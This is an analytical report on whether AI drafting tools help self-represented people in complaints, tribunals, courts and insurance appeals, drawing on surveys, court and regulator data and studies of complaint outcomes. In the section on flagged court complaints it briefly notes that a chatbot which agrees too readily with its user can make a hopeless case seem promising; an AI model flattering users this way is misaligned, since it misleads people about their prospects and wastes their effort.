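Some applicants seem to use AI during the proceedings too. Conciliators, who try to help the two sides settle, told Pivot that some applicants' language became noticeably more professional after a break, and that some took positions that contradicted what they had said earlier in the session. Text tools are of limited use at a hearing, but a claimant can now get advice from one during a break. If she doesn't understand her new position well enough to defend it, she may lose credibility.

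People with weak claims may be more inclined to accept an encouraging answer from AI, so Pivot's work doesn't show that dependence on AI makes claims weak. Careful users may also decide not to file. If ten people with hopeless cases ask a chatbot to attack their cases and eight then give up, a survey of applicants can include only the other two. The assisted group would look stronger partly because checking had removed its weak cases. This is a selection effect, but it is also a benefit of using the tool well.

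Pivot's distinction matters mainly for the success rate and for gaps among AI users. If skill with AI rises with education or experience of paperwork, the people who already handled disputes best will also gain the most from a chatbot. It is unclear how many applicants fall near each end of the spectrum, or whether people at the two ends differ in income or education.

### Free and paid tools

Greg Baker, who teaches computing at Macquarie University in Sydney, is an example of a very skilled user. *Academic credits AI agents with assist in historic Fair Work Commission victory* (So, 2026) describes how an AI tool suggested to him in October 2025 that he could move from casual to part-time work. When the university refused, he took the case to the Commission without a lawyer, using Claude and ChatGPT Pro, which costs US$200 a month. He uploaded his emails, conversations and meeting records,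 and set up AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks by themselves, to check every citation and reference in his work each day. When the university filed a late submission on the eve of the hearing, he had the tools analyse it and says he spent less than two hours on the reply. He won against a barrister and an employers' association lawyer.

Ten months of that subscription would cost US$2,000, which is little for a team that checks citations daily but a lot for someone who has just lost a job. The 60% of AI users in Pivot's survey who relied on free versions typically had tighter usage limits and less capable models. If better models produce better claims, these differences could widen the gap between richer and poorer claimants even if everyone used AI.

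The effects of Baker's money and his skill are hard to separate, though. He says ChatGPT Pro needed a lot of support at first and handled legal questions poorly, but by June newer versions could identify key concerns and handle arguments. A dismissed warehouse worker with the same subscription might never have thought of using one program to check another's citations, while a careful person with a free chatbot could do most of what Pivot describes as assisted use. Without a comparison of free and paid users with similar cases, it is impossible to say how much the subscription helps in a dispute.

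Baker expects everyone to have a tool as capable as his by August 2031. That would remove the price barrier. It would also reduce the skill needed, because the program would check citations and raise the other side's arguments. But the claimant would still have to supply the facts and recognise any that were false.

### Complaints to a US financial regulator

Surveys depend on what people admit, so other researchers look for traces of AI in the text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Bureau sends complaints about banks, lenders and credit agencies to the company for a reply and does not normally rule on them, so these complaints resemble the first step of a dispute more than an appeal.

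The team did not try to label individual complaints. Its method, which it had developed in earlier work, estimates how much of a large batch of text came from AI by comparing word frequencies:

frequency in the batch = (1 − AI share) × frequency in human text + AI share × frequency in AI text

If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 3% of the sentences in a batch, the estimated AI share of the batch is 20%. The method combines many such words to get a more reliable estimate.

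The estimated share was about 1.5% before ChatGPT, which reflects the method's false positives. It reached 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. Liang and colleagues compared areas by how urban they were and by whether the share of residents with a bachelor's degree was above or below the state median.

| Area | Estimated AI share of complaint text, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Highly urbanised | 18.2% |
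| Less urbanised | 10.9% |
| Fewer graduates | 19.9% |
| More graduates | 17.4% |
| Highly urbanised, fewer graduates | 21.4% |
| Highly urbanised, more graduates | 17.8% |

The urban-rural difference is what one would expect if access were a barrier. The education result is more surprising, because people with more schooling have usually adopted new technologies first. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI may be an equalising tool for consumers. If so, it would narrow the gap in complaint rates between people with more and less education, a gap that often accompanies the one between rich and poor.

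But the comparison is between areas, so it doesn't show who in each area used AI. Graduates in a less-educated district might have written most of its AI-assisted complaints. The figures are also shares of complaints, so they don't show whether AI led more people to complain. The wide variation between states is another reason for caution. Shares ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, while California and New York were both near 17%. Small samples could explain some of the extremes, but chance alone is unlikely to explain Missouri's 26.9%, which came from 16,807 complaints. A local factor probably contributed, such as a few people or businesses filing in bulk.

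### First-time filers and fee waivers in US courts

Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* examined who files in the US federal courts, using 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a group of cases under other statutes. It scored each complaint on how uniform its sentence lengths were, how often it used words that AI favours and how varied its vocabulary was, then flagged those with high scores. Some people naturally write this way, so the study estimated their share using complaints from before ChatGPT and subtracted it. After this correction, about 14% of the complaints written since ChatGPT without a court form had the marks of AI.

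Among complaints of this kind, first-time filers submitted 79.4% of the flagged ones and 70.2% of the others. "First-time" means that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, so some may have sued elsewhere. Even so, the result suggests that the tools reach inexperienced claimants, and it makes it unlikely that AI drafting is mainly a habit of people who sue constantly.

There is less sign that AI tools mainly reach the poor. Plaintiffs had a fee waiver in 27.3% of flagged complaints and 24.4% of the others, a difference that chance would produce about one time in eight. The waiver rate among all self-represented plaintiffs fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it, but multiplying these rates by the average number of filings per quarter suggests that the number of filings with waivers did not fall.

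| Self-represented filings per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fee waiver | about 1,760 | about 2,310 | 31% |
| Without a fee waiver | about 2,400 | about 4,120 | 72% |
| All | 4,152 | 6,423 | 55% |

Poor plaintiffs therefore filed more cases, but about three-quarters of the extra filings came from people without a waiver. If AI caused the rise, it helped both groups file but widened the gap between them. However, the waiver rate is a rough guide to income because it can change with the mix of cases, and many people who earn too much for a waiver still cannot afford a lawyer.

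Cohen-Sasson also inferred gender from plaintiffs' names. Women filed 19.7% of the flagged complaints and 15.0% of the others. This borderline result contrasts with JUSTICE's finding that chatbot users were more likely to be male.

The self-represented share fell by 2.3 percentage points in federal Social Security cases and by 3.7 points in immigration cases. These may be the most relevant figures for administrative disputes, because people in both categories are often challenging an agency's decision. The surge in self-representation was mostly in other kinds of cases. This is consistent with Shah and Levy's view that easier drafting matters less once a case depends on legal errors in an existing record. The figures don't show what is happening at the agencies and tribunals that hear disputes before they reach court.

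### What text detection misses

Both American studies can detect AI use only through its effect on wording. Cohen-Sasson notes that the flag will often miss people who used a chatbot for brainstorming, legal research, translation or light editing. Liang and colleagues add that newer models may write more like people, which could explain why the study's estimate of AI use levelled off.

These omissions are unlikely to be random, because people who rewrite a draft in their own words and add their own facts are harder to detect and are also likely to be more careful users. A flag based on wording will therefore tend to pick out people at the dependent end of Pivot's spectrum and count many of the most skilled users as non-users. This affects any comparison of flagged and unflagged complaints, including comparisons of their results.

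Differences in how thoroughly people edit AI text could also produce the education pattern in the consumer complaints. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of every 100 complainants in a well-educated area use AI and half of them rewrite the text thoroughly, which leaves 20 detectable complaints. In a less-educated area, 30 use it and 6 rewrite thoroughly, which leaves 24. The second area would appear to use AI more, although fewer people there do. There is no evidence that this happened, but the measured difference between the areas was only 2.5 percentage points, so a modest difference in editing would be enough to produce it.

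### Language, disability, age and being offline

Much less evidence exists about the people who might benefit most. The Commission acknowledged in its draft guidance that AI can help self-represented people express themselves more clearly. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) lists translation and speech transcription among the common uses that parties now have to disclose. Witnesses may use AI for both when preparing a statement. A claimant who speaks little English or cannot type because of arthritis can therefore produce a document she could not have written before.

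Translation makes the skill problem worse, though. A claimant who cannot read the English version cannot tell whether it is accurate. The Commission requires a person to check it, so she cannot rely on a second AI tool and still needs a friend or interpreter who reads both languages. Speech transcription is easier to check, since a claimant who dictates can have the text read aloud. A claimant with a cognitive disability may find it harder to judge a long, confidently worded draft than to write a short letter.

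Age is better documented, at least for access. The JUSTICE survey found chatbot use more common among the young, but its comparison stops at 64, and many disputes about pensions and care involve people over 64. Older people may have more experience of dealing with officials, which could make those who use AI better at spotting a bad answer.

This research barely covers people who are offline. JUSTICE recruited through an online panel, and the other studies covered only people who had filed a claim or complaint. An offline claimant can still benefit if a relative or an adviser uses a chatbot for her, so AI wording in a claim does not prove that the claimant had access to the tool. An adviser who knows the rules also provides skill, but a grandson who is good with computers and has never seen a refusal letter may provide only access. His grandmother may also trust the result more because it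 came from him.

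## Whether people who use AI win more often

Giving a tool to people who had no help narrows the gap only if some of them win. Researchers have measured results mainly in the US federal courts and at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In the courts, self-represented plaintiffs whose complaints appear to be written by AI do no better than others and may do worse. At the Bureau, consumers whose complaints appear to be written by AI get relief from banks and lenders more often. Neither kind of complaint is an administrative appeal, so the reasons the results differ matter as much as the results themselves.

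### More court cases, much the same endings

Excluding prisoners' cases, self-represented people accounted for about 23,000 federal civil cases a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in the year to September 2025. This growth raised the self-represented share that Shah and Levy measured, since the number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly level. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. The number of people defending themselves fell slightly, which counts against the idea that lawyers had simply become harder to afford, because that should have affected defendants too.

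To check that AI was involved, Shah and Levy ran a commercial text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The complaints came from an archive with relatively few self-represented cases, so the share is probably higher among people without lawyers. These results still can't establish whether AI caused the rise in filings, because everyone got access to ChatGPT on the same day and the only possible comparison is with earlier years.

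Measuring how these cases ended is harder, because many have not ended yet. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take 18. Cases filed three years ago have all finished, and they took a year on average. Of the cases filed nine months ago, only the short ones have finished, so the average seems to be six months. Shah and Levy avoid this mistake by counting only what happened within 180 days of filing, and only for cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended.

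| How self-represented cases ended within 180 days | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Dismissals became slightly more common and outright losses less common. Their combined share fell from about 79% to 76%, and settlements made up the difference. If the new cases had been much weaker than the old ones, that share should have risen.

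The case counts follow a similar pattern. Before AI, about 390 self-represented cases a quarter settled within 180 days and judges dismissed about 1,200. By the second quarter of 2025, there were more than 900 settlements and more than 2,500 dismissals. That is roughly 500 more settlements and 1,300 more dismissals a quarter, or around two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement, compared with three dismissals per settlement before. AI may have increased the number of wins without changing the success rate.

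A settlement can be worth a lot or almost nothing, though, and the court data do not record the amount. The 180-day limit also leaves out most cases that a judge or jury eventually decides, which is partly why wins are so rare in the table.

The cases did involve more work. Each motion, response, order or scheduled hearing adds an entry to the court's docket. In their first 180 days, self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries before AI and 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025, up 38%. The average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5, up 23%. The increase for self-represented people came from the simpler types of case, such as civil rights and foreclosure, where entries rose by 48%. Entries hardly changed in the complex types.

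Both sides' docket entries rose at about the same time, so it is unclear whether lawyers were responding to many AI-drafted motions or using AI to write more themselves. The extra activity mostly burdens claimants, who have more to read and answer but settle or lose about as often as before.

### Complaints that read like AI

Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after AI, so they cannot tell whether people who used it did better than those who did not. Cohen-Sasson tries to separate the two groups by flagging complaints with AI-like wording. To be flagged, a complaint must fall, on average, in the most AI-like quarter on the study's three measures of style.

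The main comparison covers complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a court form, in finished cases. It includes 406 flagged complaints and 1,911 others.

| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% of 47 | 8.4% of 333 |

The first two differences are too large to attribute to chance. The third could be chance, because it depends on only a few people. By these percentages, 3 plaintiffs with flagged complaints won, compared with 28 with unflagged ones. If one more flagged plaintiff had won, the two rates would have been equal. The true win rate for flagged complaints could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%, so it's unclear from these data whether AI helps or hurts people who reach a judgment.

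The flag also misclassifies some plaintiffs. It marked about 18% of the finished complaints, but the study attributes only 14% to AI, so about a fifth of the flagged plaintiffs probably wrote theirs without it. And it misses careful users who rewrote a chatbot's draft. If they did better than the flagged users, the comparison makes AI look worse than it is.

Unfinished cases cause a further problem that the 180-day method would avoid. AI use rose steeply between 2023 and 2025, so flagged complaints tend to be more recent. Recent cases that have already finished usually finished quickly, and cases that finish quickly are often dismissed. The invented example below assumes that AI makes no difference and that people file 1,000 cases each year. Half of the cases end within six months, and judges dismiss 70% of those. The other half take much longer, and judges dismiss 40%.

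| | Finished, flagged | Dismissed | Finished, not flagged | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year, 10% flagged, all finished | 100 | 55 | 900 | 495 |
| Recent year, 30% flagged, half finished | 150 | 105 | 350 | 245 |
| Both years | 250 | 160 (64%) | 1,250 | 740 (59%) |

Flagged complaints appear to fare five points worse only because more of them are recent. Cohen-Sasson warns that the results cover only finished cases and could change as the others end. The difference in recency could explain a large part of the real 7.5-point gap, but how much is unknown.

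If some of the gap is real, one explanation is that AI improves the look of a complaint more than its content. Flagged complaints cited the law more densely, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 for the others. But a federal judge deciding whether to dismiss a case mainly asks whether the facts, if true, make a plausible claim. A chatbot can add statutes to a complaint about a police stop, but only the plaintiff knows what the officer did and said, and the citations will not make her claim plausible if she leaves that out.

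Another explanation is selection. When drafting becomes easier, people may file cases they would once have abandoned, some strong and others hopeless. A chatbot that agrees too readily with its user can make a hopeless case seem promising. Flagged complaints came more often from first-time filers, which fits this account. These plaintiffs may have lost more often than experienced ones and still done better than if they had not filed.

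The two studies can both be right that the overall pattern of outcomes hardly moved and that flagged complaints did worse. If judges dismiss 18% of complaints at a rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about 1.4 points. Shah and Levy found a rise of about three points, so their figures could easily include a modest disadvantage for AI-like complaints without it standing out.

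### Court challenges to agency decisions

Most of these lawsuits were not about agency decisions. The ones that were may be more relevant to administrative disputes, and they showed a different pattern. Shah and Levy write in their conclusion that benefit appeals were among the categories with the largest increases in self-representation, but their own classification suggests otherwise. It puts the main Social Security categories, disability insurance and support for disabled people with low incomes, in the complex group, whose self-represented share barely changed. Cohen-Sasson found that the share fell in both Social Security and immigration cases. Shah and Levy's statement may hold for some smaller categories, but it does not describe disability benefits well.

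Price may be part of the reason. American lawyers who take Social Security cases usually charge a share of the back payments if they win, so a claimant with a reasonable case can often hire one without paying in advance. A chatbot therefore saves her less money than it saves someone with a small civil rights claim. A lawyer who turns down a case also gives the claimant a rough idea of its chances, which may keep weaker cases out of court.

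Immigration is more complicated, because the share can fall while the number of self-represented cases rises. The federal court in Vermont had about 45 self-represented cases a year before 2022 and 1,121 in the 2024 fiscal year. In nearly all the new cases, the plaintiffs wanted a judge to order the immigration agency to decide their applications for a green card or another immigration benefit. They had waited a long time, sometimes two years or more. Online groups shared instructions recommending Vermont, a small court with a fast docket. In one widely read guide that Shah and Levy describe, the writer drafted the claim with a free version of Microsoft Copilot, then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to improve it.

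These claims resemble the Dallas property tax letters about as closely as a lawsuit can. Every claim makes the same argument, the applicant already has the relevant facts (when she applied and how long she has waited), and the guide supplies the know-how that a first-time user of a chatbot would lack. The agency can also end the dispute by deciding the application, which it was going to do anyway. The applicant then has what she wanted, but the court may record only that she dropped the case. Data on judgments would therefore miss many of the successes, and it is not known how many of the Vermont applicants got a decision sooner.

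Applications for judicial review in England had been running at about 3,000 to 3,600 a year, but there were 2,630 in the first half of 2026. Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge of the Administrative Court, told a meeting of court users in June that he suspected people without lawyers were filing claims with AI. Guy and Tomlinson think it would be striking if he were right. They would expect AI to affect complaint systems first, since these are closer to everyday decisions and often free.

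They suggest looking at the permission stage, where a judge decides whether a claim is arguable enough to go forward. If AI were producing many hopeless claims, judges should be refusing permission more often. Official figures allow a rough check. The table's 2021 figures, from before ChatGPT, come from Local Government Lawyer's *Government data shows falls across the board*. Those for early 2026 come from Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026), and those for the following quarter come from Smulian's *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* (2026).

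| | Applications | Permission granted | Permission refused | Refused, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, whole year | 2,300 | 370 | 870 | 70% |
| January to March 2026 | 1,305 | 42 | 123 | 75% |
| April to June 2026 | 1,300 | 53 | 130 | 71% |

Applications arrived more than twice as fast in 2026 as in 2021, but the refusal rate was only slightly higher. The mix of cases does not explain this, because immigration and asylum made up about a third of applications in both periods. Judges found 15% of the cases that reached permission in 2021 to be totally without merit. In spring 2026 the figure was about the same or slightly higher, depending on how one counts withdrawn cases.

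With only 348 decisions in the first half of 2026, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. These early decisions cover about one in eight of the applications, and the remaining claims may turn out weaker or stronger. The figures also include claimants with lawyers, whose cases could hide a change among the rest. So far, though, the figures look more like a rise in claims of ordinary quality than a large increase in weak ones. AI may have helped people with arguable cases to file, or it may have had little to do with the rise.

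### ChatGPT and complaints to banks

The most encouraging evidence comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. The company complained about can offer money, offer something else, such as a correction or a change to a loan, or just explain itself. The study counts either kind of offer as relief.

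The researchers classified a complaint as AI-written only if a commercial detector gave it a score of 99% or more. By March 2024, 9.8% of complaints met that threshold. After the release of ChatGPT, consumers got relief on 49.3% of AI-written complaints, compared with 39.9% of complaints that were almost certainly written by humans.

The 9.4-point gap comes partly from the kinds of problem people complained about. After adjusting for the type of issue and the month, Shin and colleagues found a smaller gap, equivalent to roughly 5 points. Even then, as in legal aid research, people who use AI may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect the result.

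The researchers could not assign AI use at random, so they looked for what economists call an instrument, something that made people more likely to use AI but had no other effect on how the company responded. They used two features of the consumer's area, measured before ChatGPT existed: how many households had internet access, and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. People in areas with more of either were more likely to send AI-written complaints. If they also started to get more relief after ChatGPT arrived, and nothing else had changed for them, AI would be the likely cause.

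This method gives an effect of 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for the meaning of each complaint, using a numerical summary of its text. The two features did not predict relief in 624,588 complaints from 2017 to 2022, before ChatGPT was available. A separate comparison between areas where AI-written complaints eventually appeared and areas where none did gave a similar figure of 5.7 points.

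The interval is surprisingly narrow, however, given that the two features of an area only very weakly predict which of its residents used AI. By a rough calculation, an estimate based on those features alone would be far too uncertain to tell a benefit from a harm. The precision must therefore come mostly from the statistical model's assumptions about how the variables are related, and these assumptions are hard to check. The test on earlier complaints cannot rule out the effect of something else that changed after 2022. For example, businesses that file complaints in bulk might have started using AI and also be good at choosing complaints that get results.

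The same caution applies to the study's conclusion that AI is an equaliser, because it comes from the same model and the effect on any particular group is less certain than the average effect. The model implies that the people who adopted AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief, which is the opposite of what happened with Harvard's callers. That is plausible, since early use was highest in areas where many people speak another language at home. Someone who struggles to explain in English that her bank charged her twice gains more from a chatbot than a fluent writer does.

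Three experiments provide firmer evidence about how AI might help. Shin and colleagues took real complaints and asked ChatGPT to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. They asked 1,010 people to imagine handling complaints and to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. In the first experiment, with 301 members of the public, the edited versions scored about 0.31 points higher than the originals. In the second, with 303 graduates who had worked in finance, the difference was 0.32. In the third, with 406 people who had finance experience, the edited versions were the same length as the originals, and the difference fell to 0.17.

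The team had earlier shown people a set of genuine complaints, half of which had led to a payment. Those scored about 0.53 points higher than the rest. Editing raised scores by between a third and three-fifths of that difference. It did not change the facts, so the gain came entirely from presentation. The length-matched result suggests that some of the gain came from added length.

The participants were not spending an employer's money, and they could not look up the account as a real complaint handler can. A handler who can see that the bank did charge a customer twice has less reason to be swayed by how the letter is written. The experiments show that presentation can sway people who have little else to go on, but they are weaker evidence of how often it sways actual decision-makers.

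The gain may also shrink as more people use AI and a polished letter stands out less. Shin and colleagues note that their data end before companies had much reason to react. They add that a complaint handler who recognises AI writing may take the complaint less seriously, and argue that this would hurt disadvantaged consumers most. They suggest regulators could build AI help into the complaint form and check whether companies treat complaints with the same facts the same way.

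### Why a better letter may help with a bank but not a judge

The methods could explain part of the contrast between the two American settings. The detectors work differently, the complaints end in early 2024 while most of the lawsuits with AI came later, and neither study randomly assigned anyone to use AI. But there are also good reasons to expect different results in the two settings.

The first is the decision-maker's goal. A company can give in to a complaint for any reason. Refunding a $35 fee may be cheaper than arguing about it, especially when a regulator keeps a record of the response, and a clear complaint makes the refund easy to approve. A judge can't rule for a plaintiff out of sympathy. The claim has to meet a legal test, and if it fails, the quality of the writing makes no difference.

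Nobody argues against a consumer's complaint before the company decides, but a defendant in a lawsuit usually has a lawyer who first looks for a reason to have the case dismissed. Unlike a consumer complaint, which needs one good document, a lawsuit needs many filed on time, and a plaintiff who misses a deadline can lose a strong case. Some of the dismissals in the Cohen-Sasson study were for failing to pursue the case, which a well-drafted initial court filing doesn't prevent.

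The measures of success also differ. Relief from a company can mean a corrected credit report, and consumers got some kind of relief in about 40% of cases even without AI. Only a judgment counts as a win in court, so AI could have helped some plaintiffs get better settlements without adding any wins to the data.

Administrative disputes fall somewhere between the two, depending on the stage. A mandatory reconsideration of a PIP decision resembles a complaint, because an official reads the request alone, with no opponent, and can change the award. A letter that describes the claimant's difficulties under the headings that earn points could help for the same reason the edited complaints did, and could help more, since it would add relevant facts as well as polish. But the official has less freedom than a bank because the rules fix the points, and DWP does not lose a customer by refusing.

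At the tribunal hearing, the claimant's spoken answers and medical evidence count for more, and the letter counts for less. The next appeal, on a point of law, resembles the federal review of Social Security decisions, where few signs of AI have appeared so far. If this reasoning is right, AI tools will raise success rates most at the earliest and least formal stages, where most refused claimants now drop out.

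### Advertised victories and untested tools

Companies and journalists offer other evidence that AI helps people win disputes, but most of it lacks a comparison with people who didn't use AI. The best-known early tool was DoNotPay, which began in Britain as a chatbot for contesting parking tickets, a common kind of administrative dispute. In 2016 its founder, Joshua Browder, said that it had overturned 160,000 of 250,000 tickets, or 64%. Many tickets are wrong, and drivers who appeal tend to have a reason, so it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed without knowing how often similar drivers won by writing their own letters.

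DoNotPay later advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and sold subscriptions for help with many kinds of legal problems. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer and employed no lawyers to check the output. Under a settlement made final in 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and may not claim to replace a professional without evidence. The order does not show that the letters were bad, but it does show that customers had no way to know for years and that regulators learned about the alleged lack of testing only by asking the company.

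Individual victories are easier to verify. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to win a claim against the energy company SSE, which had tried to charge him for a defunct electricity meter. The case shows that a layperson using these tools can beat a large company that regularly handles disputes. But doctoral students are used to checking sources and writing at length, as is Baker, the computing lecturer who won at the Fair Work Commission. Ordinary losses by people who used chatbots are also unlikely to be reported.

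*Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a High Court judge allowed successful litigants in person to claim back the £1,488 they had spent on a subscription to an AI legal research tool. The ruling makes paid tools less risky for people with strong cases who can pay upfront, but it does not help those who cannot pay upfront or who lose. It also matters little for benefit appeals, because the social security tribunal cannot order one side to pay the other's costs.

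Advice organisations are also trying AI, and their trained advisers can catch its mistakes. In a field study published in 2024, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave about 90 American legal aid workers access to paid AI tools and randomly chose some to get extra support, such as training and examples from colleagues. About nine in ten participants said the tools made them more productive, and those with extra support reported better results on several measures. An adviser who drafts letters faster can take on more clients, so more people would have a representative even if each case went no better. But the study recorded what staff thought of the tools and did not follow their clients' cases. The Nuffield Foundation notes that advice organisations in Britain already use language models, and that AI is spreading through the justice system faster than independent evidence about its effect on the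 people the system serves.

The Dallas chatbot trial comes closest to a randomised test with people handling their own disputes, but its main result is about who filed a protest, not who ended up paying less tax.

The outcome data also describe older models. The financial complaints end in March 2024, when many people were using the first versions of ChatGPT. Shah and Levy's outcomes cover cases filed up to mid-2025, and the Cohen-Sasson data end in September 2025. Newer models invent fewer cases, can work through a whole bundle of documents and are better at asking the user for missing dates and details. That should help plaintiffs whose complaints failed because they cited the law and left out the facts. It will not help people without evidence, and it may bring in more people with weak cases, which would lower the average success rate even as individual letters improve.

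## Whether agencies, insurers and employers gain as much from cheap drafting

The outcome studies looked mainly at what AI does for claimants, but insurers, employers, lenders and agencies can use the same software. How much they gain depends on their position in the dispute. An employer whose lawyers already write competent replies will save some fees, but its replies will hardly become more persuasive. An insurer or a benefits agency makes the first decision, so a claimant who doesn't appeal a refusal loses. If software also lets it refuse more claims at lower cost, claimants could lose more from the extra refusals than they win back through better appeals.

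American health insurance is the best place to look for evidence, because patients and insurers both use AI and insurers have to publish some figures.

### From denial to external review

Insurers can refuse to pay before treatment, by denying the prior authorization that many treatments need, or afterwards, by rejecting the bill. Either way, the patient, or her doctor on her behalf, can ask the insurer to reconsider in an internal appeal. If the insurer upholds its decision, she may be able to request an external review by independent doctors, whose decision is binding on the insurer. A PIP dispute follows a similar sequence, with mandatory reconsideration in place of the internal appeal and a tribunal in place of the external review.

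External review is harder to reach than a tribunal, though. Federal rules restrict it to disputes about medical necessity, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, gave for denying in-network claims. Administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, made up 25%, and insurers labelled another 36% "other". In one reporting period, the reviewers that the New Jersey Department of Banking and Insurance uses accepted 1,337 of the 2,239 external appeals that patients filed.

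The table compares these marketplace plans with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. The Medicare Advantage figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

| 2024 | Denials | Share appealed | Appeals that changed the decision | Reversals per 1,000 denials |
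|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 93 |
| HealthCare.gov plans, bills after treatment | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% | 1 |

The marketplace figure exaggerates how passive patients are, because it counts bills rather than people, and many of the bills are small or faulty. In a Commonwealth Fund survey, about half of the privately insured adults whose household had been refused care that a doctor recommended had challenged the decision. The rest often thought a challenge would make no difference, doubted they had the right or did not know whom to contact. Of those who contested a prior authorization denial, 30% got the treatment approved, a quarter got approval for something else and a third got nothing.

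People tend to appeal the denials they have most reason to contest, so the 80.7% success rate on appeal does not mean that Medicare Advantage insurers were wrong in four out of five denials. KFF adds that insurers may have denied some requests because documents were missing. But the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and more than eight in ten appeals succeeded throughout that period. The additional appeals do not seem to have been weaker than the earlier ones, so the denials that nobody contests probably include more winnable cases.

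External reviews in New York point the same way. *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* (Clark, 2026) describes a study of 51,394 cases in which reviewers overturned 38% of denials in 2019 and 52.5% in 2025. Yearly cases rose from 4,128 to 9,805, but the data start at the end of May 2019, so the monthly increase was closer to half. One of the researchers, Ayesha Rahim, cautioned that the result could reflect the types of case that reach external review. The study also cannot show whether AI caused any of the growth.

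### What insurers have automated

Of 93 large health insurers that state regulators surveyed in 2024, 84% used AI for some purpose, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% used it for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. The tools check whether a request meets the insurer's rules, recommend a decision and write the letter. Insurers approve more than nine in ten Medicare Advantage requests, so a program that immediately approved the obvious ones would spare many patients a wait.

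Many insurers must have a medical professional review every denial, but Mello and colleagues fear that a reviewer who sees only an AI summary of the file will tend to accept the AI's recommendation. Programs that learn from past decisions may also repeat past mistakes. If a program can predict which denials patients will overturn, an insurer could use it to correct those denials early, or to keep issuing the ones that usually stand. Mello and colleagues found that there is still little evidence on how well any of these tools work.

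An insurer can refuse claims in bulk very quickly even with an older, simpler system. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a program flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the test. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests.

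The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, an algorithm used in decisions about Medicare Advantage patients' care after they leave hospital. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth Group to hand over documents about the algorithm, as Zachary (2026), in *[ICYMI] Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, recounts. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the claim denials that patients appealed were reversed. Even if correct, that figure doesn't measure the algorithm's error rate, because it excludes denials that patients did not appeal. It is also not far above the 80.7% for Medicare Advantage as a whole, which includes denials by people.

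The cost of reviewing a request helps determine which treatments an insurer saves money by reviewing. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held for insurers, hospitals and developers, puts the insurer's cost at $40–50 for each round of a prior authorization request. Suppose it is $45 and the insurer refuses 7.7% of requests, as Medicare Advantage insurers do. After appeals, about 7% of requests stay refused, so reviewing a treatment saves money only if the treatment costs more than roughly $640 (45 ÷ 0.07). The table shows how that threshold changes if software cuts the cost of review to $5, and if AI tools lead patients to appeal half of refusals with the same success rate.

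| Treatment cost above which review saves money | 11.5% of refusals appealed | 50% of refusals appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Review costs $45 | $640 | $980 |
| Review costs $5 | $70 | $110 |

More appeals raise the threshold for review by about half, but cheaper review lowers it to a ninth. Insurers could therefore start reviewing many inexpensive treatments that they now approve without review, even if patients appealed four times as often. The calculation leaves out the cost of handling appeals, and insurers might find fewer requests to refuse among cheap treatments.

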